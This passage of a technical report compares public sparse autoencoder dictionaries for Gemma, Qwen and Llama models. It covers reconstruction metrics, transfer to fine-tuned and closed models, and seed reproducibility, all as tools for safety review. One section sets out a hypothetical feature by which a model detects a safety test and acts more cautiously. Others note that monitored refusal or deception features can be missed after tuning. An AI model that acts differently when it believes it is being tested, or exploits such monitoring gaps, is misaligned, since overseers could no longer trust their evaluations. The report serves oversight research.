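| Goodfire, Llama 3.3 | outsiders | 70B | one | one | 65,536 | public |
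| Goodfire, R1 | outsiders | 671B | one | one | 28,672 (math) | public |

### What Google and Alibaba released

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for the base and chat-tuned versions of five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has 20 dictionaries, compared with eight in Llama Scope. Twelve are sparse autoencoders, one for each combination of three points in the layer, two widths and two levels of sparsity, and the other eight are transcoders.

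At four depths in each model, Google added more widths and sparsity levels, including residual-stream dictionaries with about a million features. For one setting of each kind, it also released copies trained from different random seeds. These copies are useful because the features a dictionary learns can depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in one dictionary for Llama 3 8B.

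Gemma Scope 2 also includes dictionaries that span several layers, because a model can spread one concept across layers. A crosscoder, for example, learns a single set of features for four layers. Training these dictionaries takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of layers under the straightforward method. Google trained cross-layer transcoders, which cover every layer together, only for the two smallest models.

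Most of the autoencoders use Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to give a usable reconstruction without the rest. This encourages broad features to form early in the dictionary and is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one on some inputs that the broad one should cover. Absorption is a problem for anyone searching for a concept such as deception, because a search that relies on the broad feature can miss those inputs.

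Google DeepMind's release post, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. McDougall and colleagues don't give the total computing power used or the number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot work out what repeating the project would cost.

Alibaba's suite is simpler and covers only the residual stream. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the company's Qwen team, describes 14 groups of dictionaries, two for each of seven models. Each group has one dictionary per layer, for a total of 544 across all groups. The dictionaries have 50 or 100 features active per token. Six of the models are base versions, and the seventh, the 27B model, is tuned to follow instructions.

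The Qwen team mainly wanted to use the features to develop models. In one example, a model answering an English prompt unexpectedly switched to Chinese. The team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an English answer. The team also used features to build training data and to discourage language mixing and endless repetition during training.

### Model size against coverage

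A dictionary for a large model can be easier to train than the model's parameter count suggests, because the size of a sparse autoencoder depends on the length of the activation and the number of features, not on the size of the model. Alibaba's 35B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, has a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, the same as the 1.7B model. The longest stream in Qwen-Scope is 5,120 numbers, in the 27B model. The models Goodfire used, Llama 3.3 70B and R1, have streams of 8,192 and 7,168, so they were larger by this measure too.

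Covering every layer multiplies the work. Each dictionary for Alibaba's 27B model has 81,920 features and about 840 million parameters. The 128 dictionaries have about 107 billion parameters in total, four times as many as the model.

Having a dictionary for every layer lets a researcher choose which layer to study after seeing what the model does. He et al. at Alibaba, who built a separate suite for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, wanted to find a feature that makes a model refuse requests. They first used raw activations to find the layer where a refusal direction worked best (layer 18 in the 1.7B model and layer 19 in the 4B model), then picked a feature from that layer's dictionary. Someone studying Llama 3.3 70B could run the same search, but Goodfire's dictionary for that model covers only layer 50, so it would help only if the best layer was 50.

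This tradeoff between model size and layer coverage has weakened in 2026. Kruger's mostly unlabelled suite for Gemma 4 31B and the code-trained suite for a 27B Qwen model match the developers' suites in model size and number of layers. Neither developers nor outsiders are known to have published a suite that covers every layer of a model above 35 billion parameters. Developers have kept their dictionaries for larger models private, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

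### How a few large activations distort reconstruction scores

Reconstruction is the hardest of these measures to compare fairly. Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago show why in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which also tests several of the released suites.

A few tokens, often just the first one in a passage, have enormous values in a handful of dimensions. Early layers of the model create these massive activations, which produce attention sinks like the ones Goodfire saw in R1. Because variance depends on squared distances, a few such tokens can account for most of the variance. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component, the single direction in which the activations vary most.

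A dictionary rebuilds this direction almost perfectly, since it is one large and simple signal. Suppose a share $w$ of the variance lies along it. If the error there is negligible, then

$$U_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

where $U_{\text{total}}$ is the usual unexplained variance and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share of everything outside the dominant direction.

By the usual score, one of the Qwen-Scope dictionaries, for layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, leaves 7.4% of the total variance unexplained. About 75% of the variance lies along the dominant direction. For the variance outside that direction, the formula gives an unexplained share of $0.074 / 0.25$, or about 30%, and Delisle and Tan measured 29.5%. The gap was larger for dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, which explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the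 dominant direction unexplained.

Delisle and Tan cite work by Sun and colleagues suggesting that the massive values could be mostly independent of the input, and so carry little information about the text's content. A reviewer probably cares about the remaining values.

To address this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the error outside the dominant direction by a third on Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% on the other models they tested. Anyone using an existing dictionary can at least report that error without retraining.

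### Llama Scope beside Gemma Scope

Delisle and Tan tested the released dictionaries on passages of up to 128 tokens from Wikipedia articles. Their results include the first Gemma Scope, which Google released for Gemma 2 in 2024. The table gives scores for Llama Scope and Gemma Scope at similar depths, and for one dictionary from Gemma Scope 2.

| Suite and model | Layer | Width | L0 on test text | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside the dominant direction |
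|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 131,072 | 35 | 33.4% | 33.9% |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 32,768 | 32 | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 131,072 | 32 | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 131,072 | 49 | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 16,384 | 35 | 24.9% | 38.6% |
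| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 131,072 | 58 | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 131,072 | 51 | 22.1% | 23.2% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 11.3% | 24.8% |

In the middle layers of the two larger models, most of Google's apparent lead comes from the dominant direction. The narrower dictionaries there have a similar L0, but on the usual score Gemma Scope leaves 25% unexplained and Llama Scope 37%. Outside the dominant direction, both leave about 38%. Google's dictionary is half as wide, so it still does slightly better for its size.

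Gemma Scope remains clearly better in the early and late layers. It has more active features there, but that probably explains only part of the difference. At layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, going from 58 active features to 114 in a narrower dictionary reduced the error outside the dominant direction only from 27% to 24%.

Gemma 2's activations may be easier to rebuild than Llama's, so the lead doesn't show that Google trains better dictionaries. The test text may also have put Llama Scope at a disadvantage. OpenMOSS set its thresholds to leave 50 features active on average, but only about 30 to 35 were active on these passages.

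Massive activations barely affect Llama Scope's scores because in Llama they occur mainly on the first token. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out that position reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. Delisle and Tan left out start tokens when they tested Llama Scope, as OpenMOSS had done when training it.

The first Gemma Scope looks almost as safe on average, with a typical error outside the dominant direction about 5% higher than the total error. But this error is 56% higher than the total at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, a middle layer, where researchers often look for features. In Gemma Scope 2, this error is typically about twice the total. Delisle and Tan tested only the 1B model from that suite, so the figure may not apply to the 27B model.

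Scores that trainers measure themselves are even harder to compare. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B explains 77.6% of the variance, compared with 63% to 68% for Llama Scope at layer 16. But the first dictionary had 69 features active per token, about twice as many as Llama Scope, and was tested on text from the mixture it was trained on.

### Qwen-Scope's unstated threshold

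Alibaba removed extremely long activations before training Qwen-Scope, to keep training stable. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on Qwen3-8B because, they point out, the Qwen team does not state the cutoff it used.

The choice of cutoff made no difference at layers 7 and 18, because every cutoff removed the same 0.8% of activations. At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs also removed 0.8%, but the highest removed none. With 50 features active, the dictionary left 28% of the variance unexplained under the lower cutoffs and 7% under the highest. The error outside the dominant direction stayed at about 30% under every cutoff. Reproducing a total score for layer 30 therefore requires knowing the cutoff.

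The filtering also affects how people can use the dictionaries. At layer 7, reconstructions of the full set of activations leave 102% of the variance unexplained, which is worse than always guessing the average. Without the extreme 0.8% of activations, the figure falls to 24%, as one would expect of a dictionary trained without them. Someone who replaces activations with reconstructions should probably skip the tokens with extreme activations, most of which come first in their sequence, but has to guess the cutoff.

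### Does the developer's training data help?

A developer can train a dictionary on the model's own training data, but outsiders usually cannot. Google trained its base dictionaries on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, and Alibaba used its in-house pretraining data. This could help because a dictionary can only learn features that appear in its training text, and a private corpus may cover topics that public ones lack.

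No published experiment appears to compare a developer's private corpus with a public one on the same model. The closest is *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025). Meta doesn't disclose Llama's training data, so the researchers substituted text that each model generated when given only the start-of-text marker. They then trained dictionaries on this text and on two public collections, the Pile and FineWeb, for five models including Llama 3.1 8B.

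Training dictionaries on the models' own text gave mixed results. In nine of the ten comparisons, fewer features recurred with a second random seed than when the dictionaries were trained on public text, though the difference was usually small. For Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% of features recurred, against 10.7% with the Pile and 9.4% with FineWeb. But across a wider set of seven models, the models' own text gave fewer suspicious features in five. Cho and colleagues count a feature as suspicious if it fires on more than 10% of random token sequences. Dictionaries trained on the models' own text also worked better for classifying text, for example by topic or sentiment.

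Cho and colleagues conclude that public web collections are diverse enough to cover what these models learned. Training dictionaries on text very different from a model's training data did more harm. On the base model Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features recurred when the dictionary was trained on text the model had generated, but only 13% when it was trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers.

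This is indirect evidence about private data. Text that a model writes from an empty prompt probably underrepresents rare topics, where the original corpus should help most. The dictionaries were also trained on at most 150 million tokens each. The evidence suggests that the original data gives a small advantage at best for common concepts. Nobody appears to have tested whether it helps more with material that only the developer has, such as its own safety-training examples.

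Matching the training text to the intended use may matter more, as it did for Goodfire's chat dictionaries, and anyone can download chat logs. For Google's chat models, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public datasets, had Gemma write the answers, and continued training the base dictionaries on these conversations. An outsider with the model's weights could do the same.

The amount of training text also matters, though reconstruction scores can hide its effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries trained on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, using four training methods and three language models. Reconstruction often came close to the 500-million-token result with far less data, but the features kept becoming more reproducible as the data grew. A community dictionary trained on less text could therefore match a developer's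 on variance explained and still have less reproducible features.

### Data, code and documentation

Teams that train community dictionaries often disclose more about their training data than developers do. OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope on a public corpus and released its software, so another team could repeat most of the work. Nobody outside Google or Alibaba can do that for Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope, because the training text is private. But disclosure varies among community teams, and Goodfire doesn't state how many tokens it used.

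He and colleagues at Alibaba chose a public corpus, FineWeb-Edu, over the company's own data partly to make their suite easier to reproduce. They report using between 5 and 9 billion tokens, depending on the model. However, they published their paper before the dictionaries, promising to release the code and weights in the following months.

Google discloses much more about its method than about its data. McDougall and colleagues list the learning rate, batch size and other settings. The licence lets anyone reuse the dictionaries if they give credit. Google DeepMind also provides a tutorial notebook on training JumpReLU dictionaries and another on using the suite.

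Precise documentation can help users catch serious errors. Qwen-Scope's files specify exactly where in the model each dictionary takes its input. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), this helped the researchers discover that they had tested a dictionary for the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B on activations from four layers earlier. The dictionary explained 82% of the variance in the mistaken test and 50% in the correct one. The 50% figure may be low partly because they applied a dictionary trained on the base model to the instruction-tuned version. Because the wrong layer scored higher, the score alone would not have revealed the mistake.

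### Upkeep

A dictionary does not degrade while the model's weights stay the same, but someone still has to maintain its labels and hosting, make corrections, and train dictionaries for new models.

Google has done reasonably well so far at publishing dictionaries for its own models. It followed its Gemma 2 suite with a larger one for Gemma 3, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) offers a public demonstration focused on safety-relevant features in the 27B chat model. But in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the DeepMind team says it has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders, which makes future suites less certain.

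Community releases depend on smaller teams with other work to do. For example, EleutherAI has not finished its Llama set, and Goodfire has retired its label service. Goodfire's files stayed public, so Neuronpedia could label the 70B dictionary itself. Outsiders can also do this kind of upkeep for a developer's dictionary if the developer has released the files.

### No direct test on one model

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of a developer's dictionary and an outsider's on the same layer of the same model. He et al. compare five suites of dictionaries, but only by attributes such as width, training data and layers covered.

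Qwen3-8B would be a good model for comparing community and developer dictionaries. Qwen-Scope has dictionaries with 65,536 features for every layer of the base model, with 50 or 100 active per token. The community dictionary from July 2026 has the same number of features and, going by its name, 80 active at layer 24.

The existing figures don't show which is better. Delisle and Tan measured Qwen-Scope at layers 18 and 30, on either side of layer 24, and found 67% to 76% explained without the extreme activations and 77% to 94% with them. The community dictionary's trainer reports 80%, which would be a good result if the extreme activations were excluded and a poor one if they were included. The two sets of measurements may also have used different test text.

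Community and developer transcoders could also be compared on Llama 3.1 8B, since both OpenMOSS and Meta have trained them for it. Meta used the instruction-tuned version and OpenMOSS the base version, so a fair comparison would have to run both sets on both versions. It would also have to use the same text and number of active features for each set, and measure how much each worsens the model's predictions.

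Better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve a dictionary's concept detection, according to results from SAEBench, a set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues that Delisle and Tan cite. A comparison for safety reviewers would therefore need labelled examples of the concepts they care about, such as deception or refusal, and a count of how many each dictionary detects.

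## Can a dictionary for one open model be used on another version, or on a closed model?

A dictionary trained on one version of an open model often works on a fine-tuned version too, at least in the middle layers, but some of its labels may no longer be right. Outsiders cannot use it on a closed model because they cannot compute the model's activations.

The question matters because a safety claim is about the model people use, while a dictionary describes only one checkpoint. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can change the direction that represents a concept, add a direction for a new concept, or give an existing direction a new role.

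The five-feature dictionary from the worked example shows how tuning a model can make a dictionary's reconstructions less accurate. Suppose the old model represents a concept along feature 4's direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0). With feature 4 at 2.5 and feature 3 at 3.0, the activation is (1.5, 2.0, 3.0), and the dictionary rebuilds it exactly. If tuning moves the concept to (0.8, 0.6, 0), the activation becomes (2.0, 1.5, 3.0). Feature 4 still fires, at 2.4, so its label still works, but the squared error rises from 0 to 0.49.

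If tuning moves the concept all the way to (1, 0, 0), the activation becomes (2.5, 0, 3.0). Feature 1 now fires instead of feature 4, and the error is zero again, but anyone who trusts feature 1's old label will name the wrong concept. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels still apply.

### Tests on tuned models

He et al. tested Llama Scope's residual-stream dictionaries, which were trained on the base model, on the Instruct model using about 4,000 chat histories. Only the last layer's dictionaries did significantly worse than on the base model. At layer 15, using the wider dictionary's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.090 on the Instruct model, compared with 0.162 on the base model. They caution that the dictionary may not fit the Instruct model any better, since predicting chat text may be less sensitive to errors.

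That test changed the model and the text together. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Feature Drift*. They trained dictionaries on the base versions of six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, at three depths in each. Switching the test text from SlimPajama to chat logs raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the further 2% to 3% added by switching from the base model to the tuned one.

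The base dictionaries did about 9% worse than dictionaries trained directly on the tuned models, even though those dictionaries had only a quarter as much training text. The paper's main text doesn't make clear whether the 9% is a relative change or percentage points. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in the base models' training data.

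*DLM-Scope* (2026) also found a problem at the last layer of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries from the base and tuned versions behaved almost identically in the tuned model at five of the six layers tested. At the last layer, 27, the base dictionary damaged predictions much more than the tuned one. Qwen-Scope's 50% score in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also came from the last layer of a tuned model. A reviewer who needs that layer should probably train a new dictionary for it.

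### When transfer fails

Some tuned models differ too much from their base model for its dictionary to work on them. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries transferred well for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but not for the first-generation Gemma 2B. Tuning had changed Gemma's weights by an unusually large amount.

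*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a student project, extended this work to models that other people had tuned for mathematics and Python. The arrows in the table point from the base model to the tuned one.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, tuned on mathematics | Gemma 2B, tuned on Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of the two models' activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
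| Unexplained variance | 32% → 42% | 3% → 1,127% |
| Rise in loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| L0 | 83 → 90 | 54 → 85 |
| Average correlation of a feature's strengths in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

On the tuned Gemma model, the dictionary's squared error was about 11 times that of always guessing the average activation. But about 10% of the sampled features had a correlation above 0.8, so a few may have kept their meaning.

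The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemma, because its Python version came from the instruction-tuned model and so had been tuned twice. The project also tested both models on the dictionaries' original training text, so the results don't show how well the dictionaries handle mathematics or code.

Both studies left out a small number of tokens with extremely long activation vectors when measuring reconstruction. Kissane and colleagues found that these were less than 1% of tokens, but that a dictionary trained on one version of the model reconstructed them very badly in the other, causing further errors in later layers.

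Training Mistral-7B's base-model dictionary on another 5 million tokens, using the chat model's activations, made it about as good at reconstruction as a new dictionary trained on 800 million tokens. The researchers didn't check whether its features were equally easy to interpret.

### Longer text and compressed models

A deployed model may also process much longer text than its dictionary was trained on. OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope on passages of 1,024 tokens, and He and colleagues later tested it on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens of each document, reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. This loss is modest, but reasoning models can generate longer text. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens when it trained its distilled models.

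Companies may also compress a model before deploying it, for example by pruning, which sets some weights to zero. How well a dictionary fits the compressed model can depend as much on the method of compression as on the amount. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested Google's dictionaries on pruned Gemma models. Removing the smallest 30% of weights from Gemma 2 2B raised the unexplained variance from 26.7% to 36.9%. Wanda, a pruning method that also considers how strongly each weight's input is active, raised it only to 28.3%.

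*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) similarly found that a dictionary for the original Gemma 2 2B did almost as well on a Wanda-pruned version as one trained on that version. Neither result covers quantization, which stores the weights with less precision.

### How labels go wrong

Galichin and colleagues found that the base and tuned models' activations differed substantially on 13% to 17% of tokens. Their dictionaries still reconstructed the tuned model's activations reasonably well on these tokens, but largely with different features. Of the features active in either model on such a token, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They call this feature drift, and argue that tuning mostly changes when existing features fire.

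Galichin and colleagues used a dictionary trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to pick the 64 features that best distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Only five features appeared in both lists. The model mostly stopped refusing when they removed the direction built from the chat model's list, but removing the direction built from the base model's list had a much smaller effect. A safety reviewer who chose features to monitor by studying the base model would have missed most of the features that mattered in the chat model.

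Fine-tuning can also give a direction a new effect. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They ran the base Llama model on the distilled model's reasoning, recorded its activations shortly before each backtrack, and subtracted the average activation to get a direction. Adding this direction to the distilled model's activations made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model's did not. A dictionary feature's effect could presumably change in the same way, though this direction was not a dictionary feature. A label based only on the text that activates a feature would not reflect such a change, so a reviewer would have to steer the tuned model with the feature to find it.

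Tuning also seems to add some new features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B together. These crosscoders give every feature one direction in each model, so a feature with no direction in the base model looks like a product of tuning. L1 training produced 3,176 such features, but most were artifacts. Either L1 had pushed the base model's direction to zero even though the base model had the concept, or other features had represented the same concept.

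A crosscoder trained with a variant of TopK largely avoided these errors and still found features specific to the chat model, including features for false information, personal questions and several refusal triggers. This is consistent with the good reconstruction scores if the new features are few and account for little of the variance. They could still matter a great deal for safety, and a dictionary trained only on the base model may not contain them.

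### DeepSeek R1 and its distilled models

Llama Scope R1 describes a Llama model that imitates R1, not R1 itself. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 800,000 examples from R1 for two or three passes. DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. It didn't use reinforcement learning on the models it trained to imitate R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

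Distillation passes on behaviour, but similar behaviour doesn't require similar internal activity. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a 7B Qwen model distilled from R1 could solve problems its base model couldn't, and concluded that it had learned new reasoning patterns from R1. However, Ward and colleagues' direction was already in Llama before the model was trained on any of R1's output, so the distilled model's backtracking depends partly on something it inherited from Llama.

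Goodfire also found a backtracking feature in R1 itself. This makes it more plausible that R1 and the distilled model handle backtracking similarly, but nobody appears to have compared the two features directly. Establishing whether R1 contains a given feature requires a dictionary trained on R1. The distilled model is a particularly poor guide to behaviour that R1 seldom showed in the 800,000 examples, because the smaller model had little chance to learn it.

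The distilled models are better suited to testing transfer. OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* has separate folders for dictionaries trained on SlimPajama, on mathematical reasoning, and on an equal mixture of the two. Comparing the SlimPajama dictionaries with the original Llama Scope, which used the same training corpus, would help show what distillation changed. DeepSeek also made a 70B distilled model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model Goodfire's layer-50 dictionary was built for, so researchers could test that dictionary on the distilled model without training anything new.

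### Checking whether a dictionary fits

A reviewer with both checkpoints could test an existing dictionary in four steps:

1. Confirm that the layer, the point within the layer and any scaling of the activations match the dictionary's documentation.
2. Measure unexplained variance and L0 on the old model with the old text, the old model with text typical of the new model's use, and the new model with that same text. The first change shows the effect of the text, and the second shows the effect of the tuning. Report results with and without extremely long activations.
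3. Replace the activations with reconstructions in both models, on the same text, and compare how much the next-token loss rises.
4. Check a random sample of perhaps 100 features, plus every feature that the safety claim depends on. Compare each feature's strengths in the two models, then collect new passages from the new model, including weak activations, and test whether the old label still predicts where the feature fires. Steer with the features that matter most.

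To check quickly whether a dictionary is likely to transfer, one can first compare the two models' activations on the same text. The similarity was 0.96 for Mistral, whose dictionary transferred, and 0.67 for Gemma, whose dictionary did not, but two cases are too few to set a cutoff.

The third step uses the plain rise in loss because scoring that rise relative to the one caused by zeroing the activation makes a poor dictionary look good. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, Kissane and colleagues measured a loss of 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the activation zeroed. A badly fitting dictionary that raised the loss to 2.20 would still score $(10.37 - 2.20)/(10.37 - 1.70)$, or 94%, even though the typical probability of the correct next token would have fallen by about 39%.

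There is no agreed threshold for passing these checks. If reconstruction is poor but the models are similar, a little extra training of the dictionary may fix it, and the reviewer should then check the labels again. If the labels fail, the reviewer should at least relabel the features on the new model. Even a dictionary that passes every check could lack a feature that tuning added, so a claim that the new model has no representation of some concept should rest on a dictionary trained on that model.

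### What an open model can show about a closed one

An outsider can't run these checks on a closed model, but could study an open model from the same developer, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b or Google's Gemma, and ask how far the findings apply to the closed one.

Some evidence suggests that different models have similar features. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024) matched features across models by correlating their activations, and found significant similarities in how the features were arranged. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) moved dictionaries between models of different sizes by fitting a linear map, plus a constant shift, from one residual stream to the other.

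However, both methods need activations from both models. So does the method in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which sorts features into those that two models with different architectures share and those that only one has. An outsider therefore can't use any of these methods to check whether a particular closed model resembles its open relative. The Gemma 2B failure is a reason for caution, because that dictionary stopped working on a model with the same architecture and starting weights.

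Suppose a researcher finds a feature in gpt-oss-20b that activates when a prompt looks like a safety test, and increasing its activation makes the model more cautious. This would show that an OpenAI model can represent being tested and act on it, which is a good reason to look for a similar feature in OpenAI's closed models. The researcher could send the prompts that activate the feature to a closed model and see whether it also becomes more cautious. If it does, a similar feature is more plausible, but the change could have other internal causes.

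Finding the feature in gpt-oss-20b would not show that the closed model has it, how often it fires there, or what effect steering with it would have. Failing to find it would be even weaker evidence about the closed model, because a larger model with different training could represent concepts that the smaller one lacks.

The other option is supervised access, in which an outsider works with the closed model's weights under the developer's control. The outsider could then train a dictionary on the closed model or test whether one from the open model transfers. They would need evidence that the checkpoint they examined is the deployed one, and would need to repeat the fit check whenever the developer updates the model.

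## Do two independently trained dictionaries find the same features?

Two independently trained dictionaries usually find only some of the same features. More than half of their features can differ even when both are trained on the same layer of the same model, with the same settings and the same text in the same order, and only the random seed that sets their starting weights is different. A reviewer who trains a second dictionary to check a developer's feature may therefore fail to find it even if the developer reported it correctly.

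### How to measure agreement

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so feature 500 in one dictionary normally has no special relation to feature 500 in another. Researchers compare the features' directions instead, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. A high value is very unlikely by chance. Among 131,072 random directions in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.07.

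There are two common ways to pair features. The nearest-neighbour method takes each feature in the first dictionary and finds the most similar one in the second. The Hungarian algorithm gives every feature a different partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose each dictionary has two features:

| First dictionary | Cosine with (0.28, 0.96, 0) | Cosine with (0, 0, 1) |
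|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.94 | 0 |

The nearest-neighbour method matches both features in the first dictionary to the same feature in the second, so both count as found. The Hungarian algorithm can match only one of them to that feature, so only half count as found.

The choice between nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm seldom matters in real dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, the two sets of matched features overlapped by about 98%. Nearest-neighbour matching also takes much less time and memory. EleutherAI needed eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to run the Hungarian algorithm on dictionaries with 131,072 features.

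Most researchers count two features as a match when their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. They chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the features whose two partners differ.

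Other researchers report the average cosine of all the pairs, which is easy to mistake for a percentage of shared features. An average of 0.8 could mean that every feature has a fairly close partner, or that most have a nearly identical one and the rest have none. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sensibly reports an average, a nearest-neighbour count and the strict count.

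### The 30% result

Paulo and Belrose's experiments, first published in January 2025, made seed dependence a prominent concern. They trained TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model from EleutherAI. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each dictionary and varied only the starting weights. Two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Their 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from dictionaries with 131,072 features, also trained on an MLP.

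The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. EleutherAI's blog post about the Pythia experiment gives 53%, apparently for the same layer, width and matching rule. The broad result is probably more reliable, because most features were either very similar to their match in the other dictionary or had little relation to it, with few in between.

The share of features unique to one dictionary fell only slowly as Paulo and Belrose trained more dictionaries. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. They fitted a curve to this decline, and the best fit levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unique however many dictionaries they trained.

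Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only that description could distinguish passages that activated the feature from passages that didn't with 86.5% accuracy. The feature's partner in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose selected this example because the contrast was large. Features that recurred in more dictionaries had better descriptions on average, but a significant fraction of those that occurred in only one dictionary also had good descriptions.

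Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. If they are right, no single dictionary can support a claim that a model lacks some concept.

### Which features recur

Gerasimov and colleagues studied what distinguishes the features that recur from those that don't. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. As in the earlier experiments, only the starting weights differed. For each feature $i$ in one dictionary, they calculated a reappearance rate:

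$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

On average, a second dictionary contained a match for about 75% of the first one's features. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues used narrower dictionaries, studied a different part of a different model, and counted matches with a looser rule that considers only the decoder.

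The average also combines many features that recurred in nearly every run with a smaller group that recurred in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable.

The researchers tested how much each group matters by removing features from the reconstruction and measuring the damage. Unstable features fired on about 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four times as many unstable features, which more than made up for the difference in firing rate. Removing the stable features still did far more damage, both to the variance explained and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

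The automatic labels differed too. Unstable features tended to respond to the surface form of words, such as the substring "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or groups of related words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy. A reviewer could therefore roughly guess from a label whether a feature is likely to recur.

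These results are reassuring about most features, but less so for a safety reviewer, because the damage tests average over ordinary web text. A feature for deceiving the user might rarely fire on such text, and removing it would then barely change the average, even if it had a strong effect when it did fire.

Rare features are also less reproducible in general. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) compared TopK dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds. Features that fired more than about 27,000 times per million tokens averaged a cosine similarity of 0.96 with their partners. The rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million, averaged 0.51.

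### Why good dictionaries disagree

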